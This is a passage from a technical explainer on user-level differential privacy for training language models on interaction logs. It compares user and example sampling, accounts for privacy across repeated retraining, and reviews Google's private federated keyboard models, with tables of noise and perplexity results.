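Adding one user to the log changes a step only if the trainer draws that user, which happens with probability q. The sum of clipped averages then changes by at most C. A single record has exactly this effect in example-level DP-SGD. The trainer can therefore use the same accountant, entering the number of users in place of the number of records and M in place of the batch size. Charles and colleagues state the result as

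δ(ε) = H( N(0, σ²)^⊗T , N(Bern(q), σ²)^⊗T )

This is the formula for example sampling with k = 1. Bern(q) is 1 if the user is in the cohort, which happens with probability q, and 0 otherwise. The formula does not depend on G, so a trainer can use 2 or 200 records per user with the same noise multiplier and guarantee.

As with a contribution bound, the trainer's choice of a user's records must not depend on other people's data, though it can depend on that user's own data and the current model.

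The drawback is that a log has fewer users than records, so a batch of the same size includes a larger fraction of them, and sampling adds less privacy. A batch of 1,024 is 0.4% of the Enron emails but 5.7% of the senders. Charles and colleagues also shuffled the users instead of sampling them, so the earlier caveat about shuffling applies to their user-sampling epsilons too.

### When user sampling needs less noise

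To compare the two methods fairly, Charles and colleagues give both the same compute budget of B gradients per step. Example sampling uses B separate records, while user sampling uses G records from each of M = B/G users.

Let L_ELS be the largest gradient length of any single record and L_ULS the largest length of any user's average. Suppose the trainer sets each method's clipping norm to that length, so that clipping changes nothing. After division by the batch or cohort size, the noise on each coordinate has these standard deviations:

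- example sampling: σ_ELS · L_ELS / B
- user sampling: σ_ULS · L_ULS / M = G · σ_ULS · L_ULS / B

Both have B in the denominator, so example sampling adds no more noise than user sampling exactly when

L_ELS · σ_ELS ≤ G · L_ULS · σ_ULS

The factor of G on the right-hand side puts user sampling at a disadvantage, because it divides its noise by fewer units, but two differences can offset this. Its noise multiplier is smaller because each user counts as one unit instead of up to k. Its gradients may also be shorter because averaging cancels whatever a user's records do not share.

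When G = 16 and all of a user's gradients are identical, averaging does not shorten them, so L_ULS equals L_ELS and user sampling has less noise only if σ_ELS is more than 16 times σ_ULS. If the gradients are instead unrelated, and so perpendicular, their average is shorter by a factor of √16 = 4, and user sampling has less noise if σ_ELS is more than 4 times σ_ULS.

The multipliers determine which side is larger. Suppose 1,024 users have 16 records each and training takes 1,000 steps with 256 gradients per step, at a delta of one in a million. User sampling draws 16 users per step and uses all their records. The table below shows the approximate noise with L_ELS set to 1. Its last three columns are directly comparable.

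| User-level epsilon | σ_ULS | Example sampling, σ_ELS | User sampling, gradients agree (16 · σ_ULS) | User sampling, gradients unrelated (4 · σ_ULS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 33 | 37 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 15 | 3.8 |

With unrelated gradients, user sampling needs less than a third of the noise that example sampling needs at an epsilon of 1, and 40% of it at an epsilon of 4. With identical gradients, user sampling needs about 12% more noise than example sampling at an epsilon of 1 and 60% more at an epsilon of 4.

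Real users fall in between. If every pair of a user's gradients has cosine c, their average is √((1 + (G − 1)c)/G) times as long as each one. With 16 gradients and a cosine of 0.1, the average is about 0.4 times as long. In this example, user sampling has less noise when the cosine is below about 0.8 at an epsilon of 1, or 0.35 at an epsilon of 4. This helps explain why Charles and colleagues found user sampling most useful when privacy is strict.

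They conjecture that example sampling always does at least as well as user sampling when gradients are identical. More precisely, they conjecture that σ_ELS is at most K times σ_ULS if both methods use all K records of every user and sample at the same rate. Their numerical comparisons support this, but they have not proved it for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. They prove a weaker version for one direction of a related measure called Rényi divergence, and only at whole-number orders.

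The intuition behind the conjecture is that user sampling includes either all of a user's records or none, while example sampling usually includes only a few. Both include the same number on average, but privacy loss grows faster than linearly with the size of a contribution, so occasional large contributions cause more privacy loss than frequent small ones.

The condition accounts only for noise. If users differ a lot, 256 records from nearly as many people also represent the population's writing better than 16 records from each of 16 people, which favours example sampling. Charles and colleagues acknowledge that the condition does not fully predict which method trains the better model.

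They also tested both methods on a simpler task, estimating the average of artificial data from 256 users with 16 data points each. User sampling with G = 1 did about as well as or better than example sampling in every setting. Raising G helped when each user's points varied widely, when the compute budget was large, or when epsilon was small, much as the noise condition suggests.

### Dividing the compute budget between M and G

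A trainer who can compute B gradients per step must choose between sampling many users with a few records each and fewer users with more records each. If L(G) is the typical length of a user's average gradient over G records, and σ(M) is the noise multiplier that meets the privacy target with a cohort of M users, then the noise in each update is proportional to L(G) · σ(M)/M.

Charles and colleagues propose a doubling rule. The trainer starts with a small cohort and one record per user, and compares two ratios:

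- doubling G multiplies the noise by L(2G)/L(G)
- doubling M multiplies it by σ(2M)/(2σ(M))

The trainer repeatedly doubles whichever of M and G gives the smaller ratio, until M times G reaches the budget. Charles and colleagues print the second ratio without the 2 in the denominator. But σ rises with M, so that version would never favour a larger cohort. Their version makes sense only if σ there means the noise on the average, after division by M.

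In the example with 1,024 users and an epsilon of 4, σ is about 0.95 for a cohort of 16, 1.4 for 32 and 2.5 for 64. Doubling the cohort from 16 to 32 cuts the noise by about a quarter, and doubling it again cuts the noise by about 12%. If a user's gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.1 with each other, doubling G from 1 to 2 cuts the noise by 26%, but doubling it from 16 to 32 cuts it by 9%, because by then the average consists mostly of what the records share. Starting from a cohort of 32 and one record per user, the rule would double G four times, to 16, before enlarging the cohort.

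Stack Overflow has over 300 times as many users, so the balance is different. A cohort of a few hundred is such a small fraction of its 342,477 users that σ hardly rises as the cohort grows. Doubling M therefore cuts the noise by nearly half, while doubling G cuts it by at most 29%, even if a user's gradients are perpendicular.

Experiments by Charles and colleagues support this. At an epsilon of 4, they found it better to raise the cohort to 512 users before using more than one record from each. At every budget they tried, the best number of records per user (G) was at most a tenth of the best cohort size (M).

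Earlier studies of federated learning, in which phones do the training, used 1,000 users with 256 records each on the same dataset, because communication with phones limits how many users can take part in each step. A data centre does not have this limit, and using 4,096 users with 64 records each gave a lower loss for about the same computation (262,144 gradients per step instead of 256,000).

Charles and colleagues checked the doubling rule against a search over values of G from 1 to 256 and of M from 32 to 4,096, at four epsilons from 1 to 64. On both Stack Overflow and CC-News, the doubling rule usually did as well as a rule that used advance knowledge of which doubling would lower the loss more. They also compared it with simpler strategies, including always choosing the largest possible cohort or always choosing the largest possible G.

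The rule requires an estimate of L(G). To get one, the researchers measured the average gradients of 128 randomly chosen users on the model before fine-tuning and took the median length. The theory requires the maximum, but they found that the median worked well. This measurement uses private data without noise, so a company that wanted its guarantee to cover the whole procedure would have to make the measurement private too, or take it from similar public text.

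### Which text to take from each user

User sampling does not require a user's text to come in fixed records, so Chua and colleagues were able to test a method they call random chunks. For each sampled user, they joined all the records into one document and cut out passages at random, each as long as the model's maximum record length. A passage can start in the middle of one email and end in the middle of the next.

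They compared random chunks with the five selection rules they had tried when sampling examples, using ten records or passages per user. The table gives perplexity for random chunks and two of those rules.

| Dataset and choice of text | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, random chunks | 34.01 | 31.32 | 29.87 |
| Enron, random emails | 34.22 | 31.85 | 30.22 |
| Enron, shortest emails | 35.68 | 32.91 | 31.19 |
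| BookSum, random chunks | 27.31 | 27.10 | 26.93 |
| BookSum, random records | 27.38 | 27.16 | 27.01 |
| BookSum, shortest records | 27.42 | 27.16 | 27.02 |

Random chunks had the lowest perplexity in all six comparisons. The advantage over random records was small, at most 1.7% on Enron and 0.3% on BookSum. Chua and colleagues attribute it to more varied training text and to passages that cross record boundaries.

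Text length may also play a part. Of the Enron emails randomly selected for example sampling, 73% were shorter than the maximum, so a full-length passage often contains more text than an email. That would fit the poor results for the shortest emails. Neither explanation affects the guarantee, because each user's average gradient is clipped regardless of how much text went into it.

Chua and colleagues also varied the number of records per user.

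| Dataset and epsilon | G = 2 | G = 5 | G = 10 | G = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, ε = 1 | 34.37 | 35.02 | 34.01 | – |
| Enron, ε = 3 | 31.31 | 31.92 | 31.32 | – |
| Enron, ε = 8 | 30.12 | 30.29 | 29.87 | – |
| Enron, no noise | 22.87 | 19.67 | 18.64 | – |
| BookSum, ε = 1 | 27.62 | 27.38 | 27.38 | 27.35 |
| BookSum, ε = 3 | 27.29 | 27.19 | 27.18 | 27.17 |
| BookSum, ε = 8 | 27.11 | 27.02 | 27.01 | 27.00 |
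| BookSum, no noise | 24.38 | 24.22 | 24.12 | 24.11 |

The paper's claim that quality improves steadily as G grows is roughly true of BookSum but not of Enron with noise. Nearly all of the gain on BookSum comes from going from two records to five. On Enron with noise, five emails per sender were worse than two at every epsilon, and ten were barely better than two. Half the senders have no more than two emails, so a larger G offers little new text for them.

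A larger G requires more computation but not more noise. Chua and colleagues did not hold the compute budget fixed, as Charles and colleagues did, so spending the same computation on more users might have helped more. Chua and colleagues suggest ten records per user as a good compromise for BookSum.

User sampling was also less sensitive to the clipping norm than example sampling in experiments on BookSum at an epsilon of 1. The lengths of users' average gradients should vary less than the lengths of single gradients, so a badly chosen clipping norm does less damage. This matters because each extra training run to find a good norm takes computation and, strictly speaking, uses some of the privacy budget.

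### Using less noise when users agree

Standard user sampling adds enough noise to hide an average gradient of length C in any direction. This is more than necessary if all users' average gradients lie within a distance τ of each other, where τ is much smaller than C. Removing one user then moves the overall average only slightly, and noise proportional to τ would be enough to hide the change.

As described earlier, if all users' records come from one common distribution, τ shrinks in proportion to roughly 1/√m, where m is the number of records per user. Several methods try to use this. But privacy must hold even when users' data do not agree, so each method has to test for or enforce agreement privately.

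For a list of single numbers, the procedure from Levy and colleagues privately finds an interval of width 4τ where the users' values lie, moves any value outside the interval to its nearest end, and adds noise proportional to τ to the average. For gradients, it first applies a random rotation, which spreads each vector's length evenly over its coordinates, and then applies the same steps to each coordinate separately.

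Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem for training requires about √(dT)/ε users, where d is the number of weights and T is the number of steps. For 125 million weights, 2,000 steps and ε = 1, that is about 500,000 users, more than the Stack Overflow dataset has. Training only a small set of added weights would reduce the number of users needed.

They also show that more records per user cannot replace more users. Doubling the number of users halves the error due to privacy, but doubling each user's records does not. With a fixed number of users, some error remains even if each user supplies unlimited data.

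In *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User*, Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues give a general recipe for turning any example-level method into a user-level one. Privacy adds to the number of users a task requires, and this addition shrinks by a factor of about √m when each user has m records. With 16 records per user, privacy would add about a quarter as many users as it would with one record each.

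The procedure from Ghazi and colleagues looks for a small group of users to remove so that the result depends little on which few of the remaining users are also left out. If it finds one, it runs the example-level method on the remaining data. Otherwise, it returns nothing. Ghazi and colleagues acknowledge that this is computationally inefficient, with a running time that grows with the number of possible outputs. A model with 125 million 16-bit weights has two to the power of two billion possible settings, so the procedure is useful for proving how much data is needed in theory, but not for training a language model.

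Asi and Liu (2023), in *User-level Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, came closer to a usable method. Their training step takes each user's average gradient and proceeds as follows.

1. Count how many pairs of users have averages within τ of each other, and compare a noisy version of the count with a threshold. If too few pairs are close, stop training.
2. For each user, count the users whose averages lie within 2τ. Keep the user if that includes at least two-thirds of everyone, and drop the user if it includes fewer than half. In between, keep the user with a probability that rises with the count.
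3. Average the gradients of the users who remain and add noise in proportion to τ.

Because the probability in step 2 changes gradually, one person's presence has a limited effect on which other users stay. With a fixed cut-off, adding a single user could cause many others to be kept or removed. The method also needs far fewer users than Levy and colleagues' method. For 2,000 steps, an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million, its theorem requires about 300 users, regardless of the model's size.

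Asi and Liu prove that their method achieves the best possible error, up to logarithmic factors, when all users' records come from the same distribution and the loss function is convex (roughly, it has a single valley). Language models satisfy neither assumption, so this accuracy is not guaranteed for them, although the privacy guarantee still holds.

### The test on real text

Chua and colleagues checked whether Asi and Liu's method would add less noise than standard user sampling on Enron and BookSum. For most values of G and epsilon, it does so only if τ, which measures how far apart users' average gradients are, is below about 0.1 of the clipping norm. They measured a ratio of around 1 in both datasets, so the method would not reduce the noise for most values of G and epsilon.

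The required ratio is so low because two other parts of the method increase the noise. In the version that Chua and colleagues describe, the noise is proportional to τ · √(8 ln(e^ε · T/δ)). At an epsilon of 3, a delta of one in a million and 1,000 steps, the square root is about 14, so τ has to be below 0.07 of the clipping norm just to offset this factor. The agreement check also uses half of epsilon, which raises the noise further.

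Two gradients of length C are within 0.1C of each other only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.995. Nearly all users' gradients would have to point in almost the same direction, whatever the users wrote about. Perpendicular gradients of that length are about 1.4C apart, so the measured ratio suggests that users' average gradients had little in common.

The check would almost certainly fail and stop training unless τ were set so high that the method added more noise than standard user sampling. Collecting more records per user would lower the required τ only slowly. Even if all users' records came from one distribution, reducing τ by a factor of ten would take 100 times as many records from each user.

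Chua and colleagues conclude that the assumption of a common distribution is too restrictive for real text, and they call for theory based on more realistic assumptions. The test covers only two datasets and at most 50 records per user. Agreement could be closer in a narrow task, such as learning a form that everyone fills in the same way.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. In *Linear-Time User-Level DP-SCO via Robust Statistics*, Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2025) say that Asi and Liu's method needs about as many gradients as the number of records to the power of 1.5, multiplied by a measure of how sharply the loss curves. For Enron, that is 118 million gradients before multiplying by the curvature measure, or about 490 passes through the emails.

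The paper's own method needs a number of gradient computations proportional to the number of records. It replaces the search for outliers with medians and trimmed means, computed separately for each coordinate. A median moves by at most as much as the values it summarises, so the method can limit how far one user can shift the whole course of training. The theorem still assumes a common distribution and a convex loss, and it adds a condition on the loss's curvature that the paper calls somewhat restrictive.

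Charles and colleagues avoid these procedures because they consider them hard to run at scale on the processors used for language models. Instead, they take the plain average of each user's gradients and apply ordinary clipping.

### Loading data by user

Ordinary training software reads a stream of shuffled records without tracking who wrote them. Example sampling can work the same way once the trainer has applied the contribution bound. For user sampling, the software must quickly find a random user's records, choose some of them and keep them together until it has averaged their gradients. Chua and colleagues point out that this may require changes to the data-loading software, and advise trainers to consider that work when choosing between the methods.

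In a log sorted by date, one person's records may be scattered over thousands of files. Charles and colleagues first reorganised their datasets by user with Dataset Grouper, a tool that also lets training software go through users efficiently. They then used the FAX library to divide the cohort among many processors. If a user's records are split across processors, those processors must combine their results before clipping, because clipping each part separately would let that user contribute more than C.

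Users with few records create a smaller inefficiency. A cohort of 4,096 users with up to 64 records each needs at most 262,144 gradients, but a user with two records fills only two of their 64 slots. Unless the software packs the records tightly, the hardware spends part of each step processing padding.

Once the data is in place, a step of user sampling does not take much longer than a step of example sampling. In the timing tests by Chua and colleagues, it took about 1% longer on GPT-2 small and about 6% longer on GPT-2 large.

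## Logs that grow and models that are retrained

Each guarantee described so far covers one training run. A company that trains on an interaction log usually retrains as new records arrive, and a person who keeps using the service can contribute to every run. Anyone who saves a copy of each model can combine what the models leak about that person.

Privacy loss accumulates across retrained models even when each user's contribution is bounded. If a trainer retrains monthly and keeps at most ten of a user's chats each month, the user still influences twelve models a year. Reusing the same ten chats would not help, because each run gives an observer more noisy information about them.

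### How privacy loss adds up

The best possible total for a series of different (ε, δ) guarantees is hard to compute. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proposed zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a guarantee that is much easier to add up. It has one parameter, ρ (rho), and smaller values mean stronger privacy.

The definition uses the privacy loss Z. For any outcome of training, Z is the natural logarithm of the outcome's probability under one dataset divided by its probability under a neighbouring one. A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every α above 1,

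(1/(α − 1)) · ln E[e^((α−1)Z)] ≤ ρα

E is the average over the outcomes that the first dataset produces, and the left side is the Rényi divergence of order α. The condition makes large privacy losses rare. They are roughly no more likely than if Z were drawn from a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. One release with Gaussian noise and noise multiplier σ has ρ = 1/(2σ²).

If one model satisfies ρ₁ and another satisfies ρ₂, the two together satisfy ρ₁ + ρ₂. The standard conversion back to epsilon is

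ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

Suppose a company trains a new model every month with a user-level ρ of 0.1. The table gives the total privacy loss, at a delta of one in a million, for a user whose data goes into every model.

| Monthly models | Total ρ | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| 24 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 60 | 6.0 | 24.2 |

A user who contributes logs all year has a total epsilon of 9.3 across the twelve models, although each model looks fairly private on its own, with an epsilon of 2.45. This total is much lower than the 29.4 that comes from adding the twelve epsilons, just as advanced composition gives a lower total than plain addition for the steps of one run.

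A user's total privacy loss depends on which records each training run uses. If the company trains each model only on the latest month of records, a user who leaves in February adds nothing to later models. If it retrains on the whole log, that user's total keeps rising until the company deletes the user's records. Deletion stops further loss but does not undo the loss from models already released.

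A company can also set a yearly limit in advance. To keep the total ρ at 0.1 over twelve models, each model must have a ρ of about 0.0083, which takes about 3.5 times as much noise if nothing else changes. Alternatively, the company could split its users into twelve groups and train on one group each month. Each user's yearly ρ would then stay at 0.1, but each model would learn from only a twelfth of the users.

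### Guarantees for a day or a month

Another option is to protect a shorter stretch of each user's activity. Neighbouring datasets then differ by everything one user did in one month (a user-month unit) or one day (a user-day unit).

If each monthly model is trained only on that month's records, each user-month contributes to only one model. The company can then report a ρ of 0.1 per user-month indefinitely. This protects a single event well, such as an afternoon spent searching for a divorce lawyer.

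It protects a habit less well, because someone who looks up buses to a dialysis clinic every week leaves evidence in all twelve months. The total ρ for that habit is still 1.2, as in the table, since the new unit changed only the number the company reports.

The protection is weaker still if one training run uses a whole year's log and adds only enough noise to hide one month. Bun and Steinke prove that a guarantee of ρ for one unit becomes k²ρ for k units. If ρ is 0.1 for one month, it is 14.4 for twelve months, which gives an epsilon of about 43. The noise no longer differs from month to month, so a pattern that repeats all year is easier to detect.

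Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting whole users, or larger units, whenever possible. They consider smaller units such as user-month suitable for some applications, particularly when the trainer also tests the trained model against realistic attacks.

### Learning from what people type

Phone keyboards offer the longest record of user-level training in practice. A keyboard model suggests the next word and corrects mistakes, and it works better when trained on text typed on phones than on books. The phone text includes passwords and private messages, and one person types thousands of words.

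*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) adapted federated learning to protect whole users. In each round, some phones download the current model and take several training steps on their own text. Each phone sends back the change in the model's weights, clipped to a maximum length, and the server averages the changes and adds noise. This is a form of user sampling in which each user contributes a series of training steps.

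"Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models" tested its method on Reddit posts from 763,430 users, with 1,600 tokens from each. The model had 1.35 million weights. Its first guess at the next word was right 17.62% of the time without privacy, and 17.49% of the time at an epsilon of 4.6 and a delta of one in a billion. By comparison, training on a different kind of text could lower accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

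McMahan and colleagues estimated the private model's accuracy from a smaller training run. They calculated that the full private run, with 5,000 users per round, would take roughly 60 times as much computation as ordinary training, so they trained with 100 users per round and kept the same amount of noise on the average update. In a separate check, models trained with 100 and 1,250 users per round had almost identical accuracy.

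The epsilon also depends on choosing users at random. Over 5,000 rounds, each user would take part about 33 times. If an observer knew which rounds those were, the total ρ would be about 16 and epsilon about 53.

### Why phones cannot be sampled at random

A server cannot pick phones at random because most are unavailable at any given moment. A phone takes part only when it is charging, idle and connected to an unmetered network. Many phones meet these conditions at night, so the time of a round can reveal something about who took part. Google trained earlier keyboard models with clipping and noise but gave no formal privacy guarantee for them because the phones were not sampled at random.

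*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) presents a training method, differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader (DP-FTRL), that does not need random sampling. DP-FTRL instead reduces the noise required through the way it adds noise, so its guarantee holds whatever order the data arrives in.

In plain gradient descent, the current weights depend on the sum of all updates so far, so the noise that matters is the noise in that sum. If every step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the sum after 1,023 steps has a standard deviation of about 32.

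DP-FTRL instead adds noise to blocks of updates, arranged as a tree. It draws noise once for each update, once for each pair, once for each group of four, and so on. The sum of the first seven updates consists of a block of four, a block of two and a single update, so it contains three draws instead of seven. The sum of the first eight is one block with one draw, so at step eight the method subtracts the three old draws and adds a new one.

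Each draw has to be larger because each update belongs to several blocks. Over 1,023 steps, that is at most ten blocks, so each draw needs a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. A running sum contains at most ten draws, so its noise has a standard deviation of at most 10, compared with about 32 for independent noise. This assumes that each user takes part once.

Repeated participation is harder to analyse. Kairouz and colleagues corrected the conference version of their paper because they had overlooked in one proof that a user could contribute several times to the same block. After the correction, DP-FTRL still outperformed DP-SGD with random sampling at large epsilons, although for long training runs the advantage started at a higher epsilon than they had first reported.

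### Noise that partly cancels

A tree is only one way to arrange the noise. Matrix-factorization methods search for a better one. Let X be a table with one row for each step's summed updates, and let A be the matrix that turns those rows into running sums. The method writes A as a product BC, adds independent noise Z to CX, and multiplies the result by B:

B(CX + Z) = A(X + C⁻¹Z)

Training uses the right side, which is the updates plus C⁻¹Z, a mixture of new and old noise. Where C⁻¹ has negative entries, a step subtracts some of the noise added in earlier steps. Ordinary DP-SGD is the case where C⁻¹ does not mix noise across steps.

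For example, if each step adds a fresh draw and subtracts half of the previous one, only half of each old draw remains in the running sum. The corresponding matrix C spreads each update over the current and later steps with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so hiding one participation requires draws about 15% larger. After 1,000 steps, the running sum has noise of about 18, compared with 32 for independent draws. Better matrices subtract smaller shares of many earlier draws.

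*A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that one such method lowered the ρ of a production keyboard model from 0.52 to 0.24, with all other settings unchanged. That method has to store a long history of noise, which often takes as much space as hundreds or thousands of copies of the model. The paper's version keeps only about four running totals of past noise, each fading at its own rate, and performs nearly as well.

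### How often a phone takes part

Without random sampling, the guarantee depends on the maximum number of rounds in which a phone takes part and the minimum number of rounds between participations. The minimum gap matters because methods with correlated noise combine updates from different steps. If a phone takes part again too soon, its old and new updates overlap strongly, and hiding them takes more noise.

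A timer on each phone enforces the gap by making the phone wait for a fixed period, such as 48 or 144 hours, before it can take part again. The longest gap that can be guaranteed is the number of phones divided by the number used in each round. With a million phones and 6,500 per round, that is 153 rounds. Languages with fewer speakers have fewer phones, so they tend to get weaker privacy guarantees.

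### Google's published guarantees

Google launched its first keyboard model with a formal privacy guarantee in February 2022. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), the model predicted the next word for Spanish-language users of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, and its guarantee had a ρ of 0.81. *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (2022) calls this the first launch of any language model trained on user data with a formal user-level guarantee.

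*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) then described more than twenty models with 2.4 million to 6.4 million weights. Their ρ values ranged from 0.25 to 1.86, which correspond to epsilons of 4.49 and 13.69 under a detailed privacy accountant with a delta of 10⁻¹⁰. Google also adopted a rule requiring differential privacy for all future Gboard language models.

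The table covers five next-word models that the researchers tested on live users. All were trained with 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7. Accuracy is how often a prediction matched the word the user finally typed.

| Language | Estimated phones | Timer | Most rounds per phone | ρ | Gain in accuracy | Model it replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (Germany) | 3.24 million | 48 hours | 4 | 0.48 | 12.49% | word-sequence counts |
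| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 48 hours | 8 | 1.86 | 7.82% | word-sequence counts |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 million | 144 hours | 3 | 0.35 | 0.48% | private neural network |
| English (India) | 7.72 million | 96 hours | 6 | 1.14 | 0.40% | non-private neural network |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 144 hours | 3 | 0.45 | 0.29% | non-private neural network |

The large gains in Germany and Portugal come from replacing a much simpler kind of model, so they are weak evidence of how privacy affects performance. The results from India and Brazil are more informative because they compare the private models with networks trained without noise, and the private models matched those networks. In the United States, the private models also stayed accurate, but users picked their suggestions 0.3% to 0.4% less often.

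In Spain, much of the fall in ρ, from 0.81 to 0.35, came from a longer timer. The 2022 model's 24-hour timer kept each phone's turns at least 313 rounds apart, and the newer model's 144-hour timer raised that minimum to 526 rounds.

### What these guarantees cover

The privacy unit is a device, so the earlier caveats about people who own several devices or share one also apply. If a user takes part with two phones, the k²ρ rule raises ρ from 0.25 to 1.0.

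Xu and colleagues also state that each guarantee covers a single training run. It excludes the runs used to choose the settings, the live tests used to choose the final version, and other models trained on the same phones. A phone in Spain could have contributed to the next-word models of 2022 and 2023 and to a separate model that ranks corrections, which had a ρ of 0.89. The combined ρ for all three models is 2.05. At a delta of one in ten billion, the standard conversion gives an epsilon of about 16, although no single model's epsilon exceeds 10.

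### The 2026 system

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a new Google system that moves training from phones to trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a server whose contents the operator cannot read. Phones upload encrypted text along with a policy that names the programs allowed to process it. Google publishes those programs, so outsiders can check how they add noise. The protection relies on the hardware, which has known security weaknesses.

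Collecting the text first also means the server no longer has to wait for phones to become available, so it can use every upload equally often and space repeated uses of the same upload as far apart as possible. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days, out of 35.5 million that were available at some point. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

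For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the new schedule reduced the maximum number of rounds per phone from eight to three and raised the minimum gap between a phone's rounds from 561 to 1,822. The new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16 to reach a ρ of 0.232, while the old one would have needed 9.54. Training length still matters because beyond about 5,470 rounds, some phones would take part a fourth time and the required noise would suddenly rise.

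Daly and colleagues then compared English models in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. The best new model had a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model in service. At a delta of one in ten billion, the standard conversion turns these values into epsilons of about 4.7 and 8.3. Typing speed and the share of words that users changed stayed about the same.

Training took three weeks instead of two months. If Google used the extra speed to retrain more often, that could cancel the privacy gain. A phone that contributed to a new model every three weeks would accumulate a ρ of about 3.7 in a year, compared with about 3.8 under the old system with a new model every two months. Daly and colleagues report ρ for single models and do not add it up across successive models.

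If training crashes and the program reruns a round with fresh noise, an observer could see two noisy results from the same data. The new system prevents this accidental form of repeated release by never restarting from a point before the last published result.

The operator can currently see which encrypted uploads each round uses, though not what they contain. Hiding that choice may lower ρ further without adding noise, because it would restore the privacy benefit of random sampling.

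### From keyboards to chatbots

The OpenAI and Anthropic privacy notices include no such guarantee for models trained on conversations. Google's keyboard results are also hard to transfer to chatbots, because the new system has so far trained models of at most 10 million weights, while large chatbots have billions. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models would need graphics processors inside the protected environments and faster communication between machines.

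## What each guarantee costs in model quality

Suppose two search companies each train a model at an epsilon of 8, but one protects single queries and the other protects whole users. The second model will usually predict text less well, but its guarantee is much stronger. For a customer with 100 queries, group privacy raises the first company's epsilon to 800, which is too large to give meaningful protection. To interpret a loss of quality, we therefore need to know which unit is protected as well as the epsilon.

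### One average, two units

The simplest case is a single noisy average of gradients. A company has one million records, 100 from each of 10,000 users, and uses them all at once. Every gradient has length 1, and the clipping norm is also 1.

Suppose 10,000 users contribute 100 records each. To protect individual records, the trainer adds up the million gradients, adds noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate and divides by a million. To protect users, the trainer averages each user's 100 gradients, adds up the 10,000 averages, adds noise with the same standard deviation and divides by 10,000. Both procedures estimate the same average gradient, but the second estimate has 100 times as much noise because the divisor is 100 times smaller.

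If each user's records are similar, nothing reduces this factor of 100. If they are unrelated, a user's average has a length of about 1/√100, or 0.1. The trainer can then lower the clipping norm to 0.1 without shortening any average, which reduces the noise to about ten times the example-level amount.

The last column of the table gives the total length of the noise when the trainer updates a million weights. This length is √1,000,000 = 1,000 times the noise on one weight.

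| What the guarantee protects | Noise on each weight | Total length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| One record | σ/1,000,000 | 0.001σ |
| One user, records unrelated | σ/100,000 | 0.01σ |
| One user, records agree | σ/10,000 | 0.1σ |

Suppose σ is 1 and the useful part of the gradient, which all users share, has length 0.01. This part is ten times as long as the example-level noise. It is as long as the user-level noise if each user's records are unrelated, and a tenth as long if they agree. Real users fall between these two cases. If each pair of a user's gradients has a cosine similarity of 0.1, user-level noise is about 33 times the example-level noise.

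### Why more users help

In the user-level average, the noise on each weight is σC divided by the number of users, so doubling the number of users halves the noise. Adding records from the same users reduces it less, if at all. To match the example-level noise, the company would need 100,000 users if each had 100 unrelated records, or a million users if each user's records were similar.

When training uses small random batches, a larger log also reduces the noise required, because each user is less likely to be in any one batch. Suppose a trainer draws 1,000 users per step for 2,000 steps, with an epsilon of 4 and a delta of one in a million. Increasing the number of users in the log from 10,000 to 100,000 lowers the required noise multiplier from about 5.4 to about 0.9, roughly a sixth, for the same amount of computation.

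Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, show the effect of numbers in a much smaller problem. They used private Enron emails, with a user-level guarantee, to choose how much a model should learn from each of 16 public text collections before fine-tuning. They then used cosine similarity to measure how closely this choice matched the one they would have made without privacy. A perfect match scores 1, and giving all 16 collections equal weight scores 0.40.

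At an epsilon of 1, emails from six users gave a similarity of 0.12, which is worse than ignoring the emails. Emails from 12 users gave 0.61, and emails from 59 gave 0.99. The six users' emails contained enough information for the task, since they gave a similarity of 0.98 at an epsilon of 10, but the noise added at an epsilon of 1 obscured it.

Google's keyboard models could match networks trained without noise because they were trained across millions of phones. Experiments on public datasets have far fewer users and generally show larger losses in quality.

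### Emails and book summaries

Chua and colleagues give the clearest figures for a user-level guarantee on a language model. The table shows the perplexity of GPT-2 small after fine-tuning with ten records per user. The figures in brackets are the increases over the same method without noise. The example-sampling rows use randomly chosen records. For BookSum, each book is treated as a user.

| Data and method | No noise | ε = 8 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
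|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, example sampling | 19.53 | 28.51 (+46%) | 31.45 (+61%) | 35.23 (+80%) |
| Enron, user sampling | 18.64 | 29.87 (+60%) | 31.32 (+68%) | 34.01 (+82%) |
| BookSum, example sampling | 25.62 | 27.00 (+5%) | 27.15 (+6%) | 27.31 (+7%) |
| BookSum, user sampling | 24.12 | 27.01 (+12%) | 27.18 (+13%) | 27.38 (+14%) |

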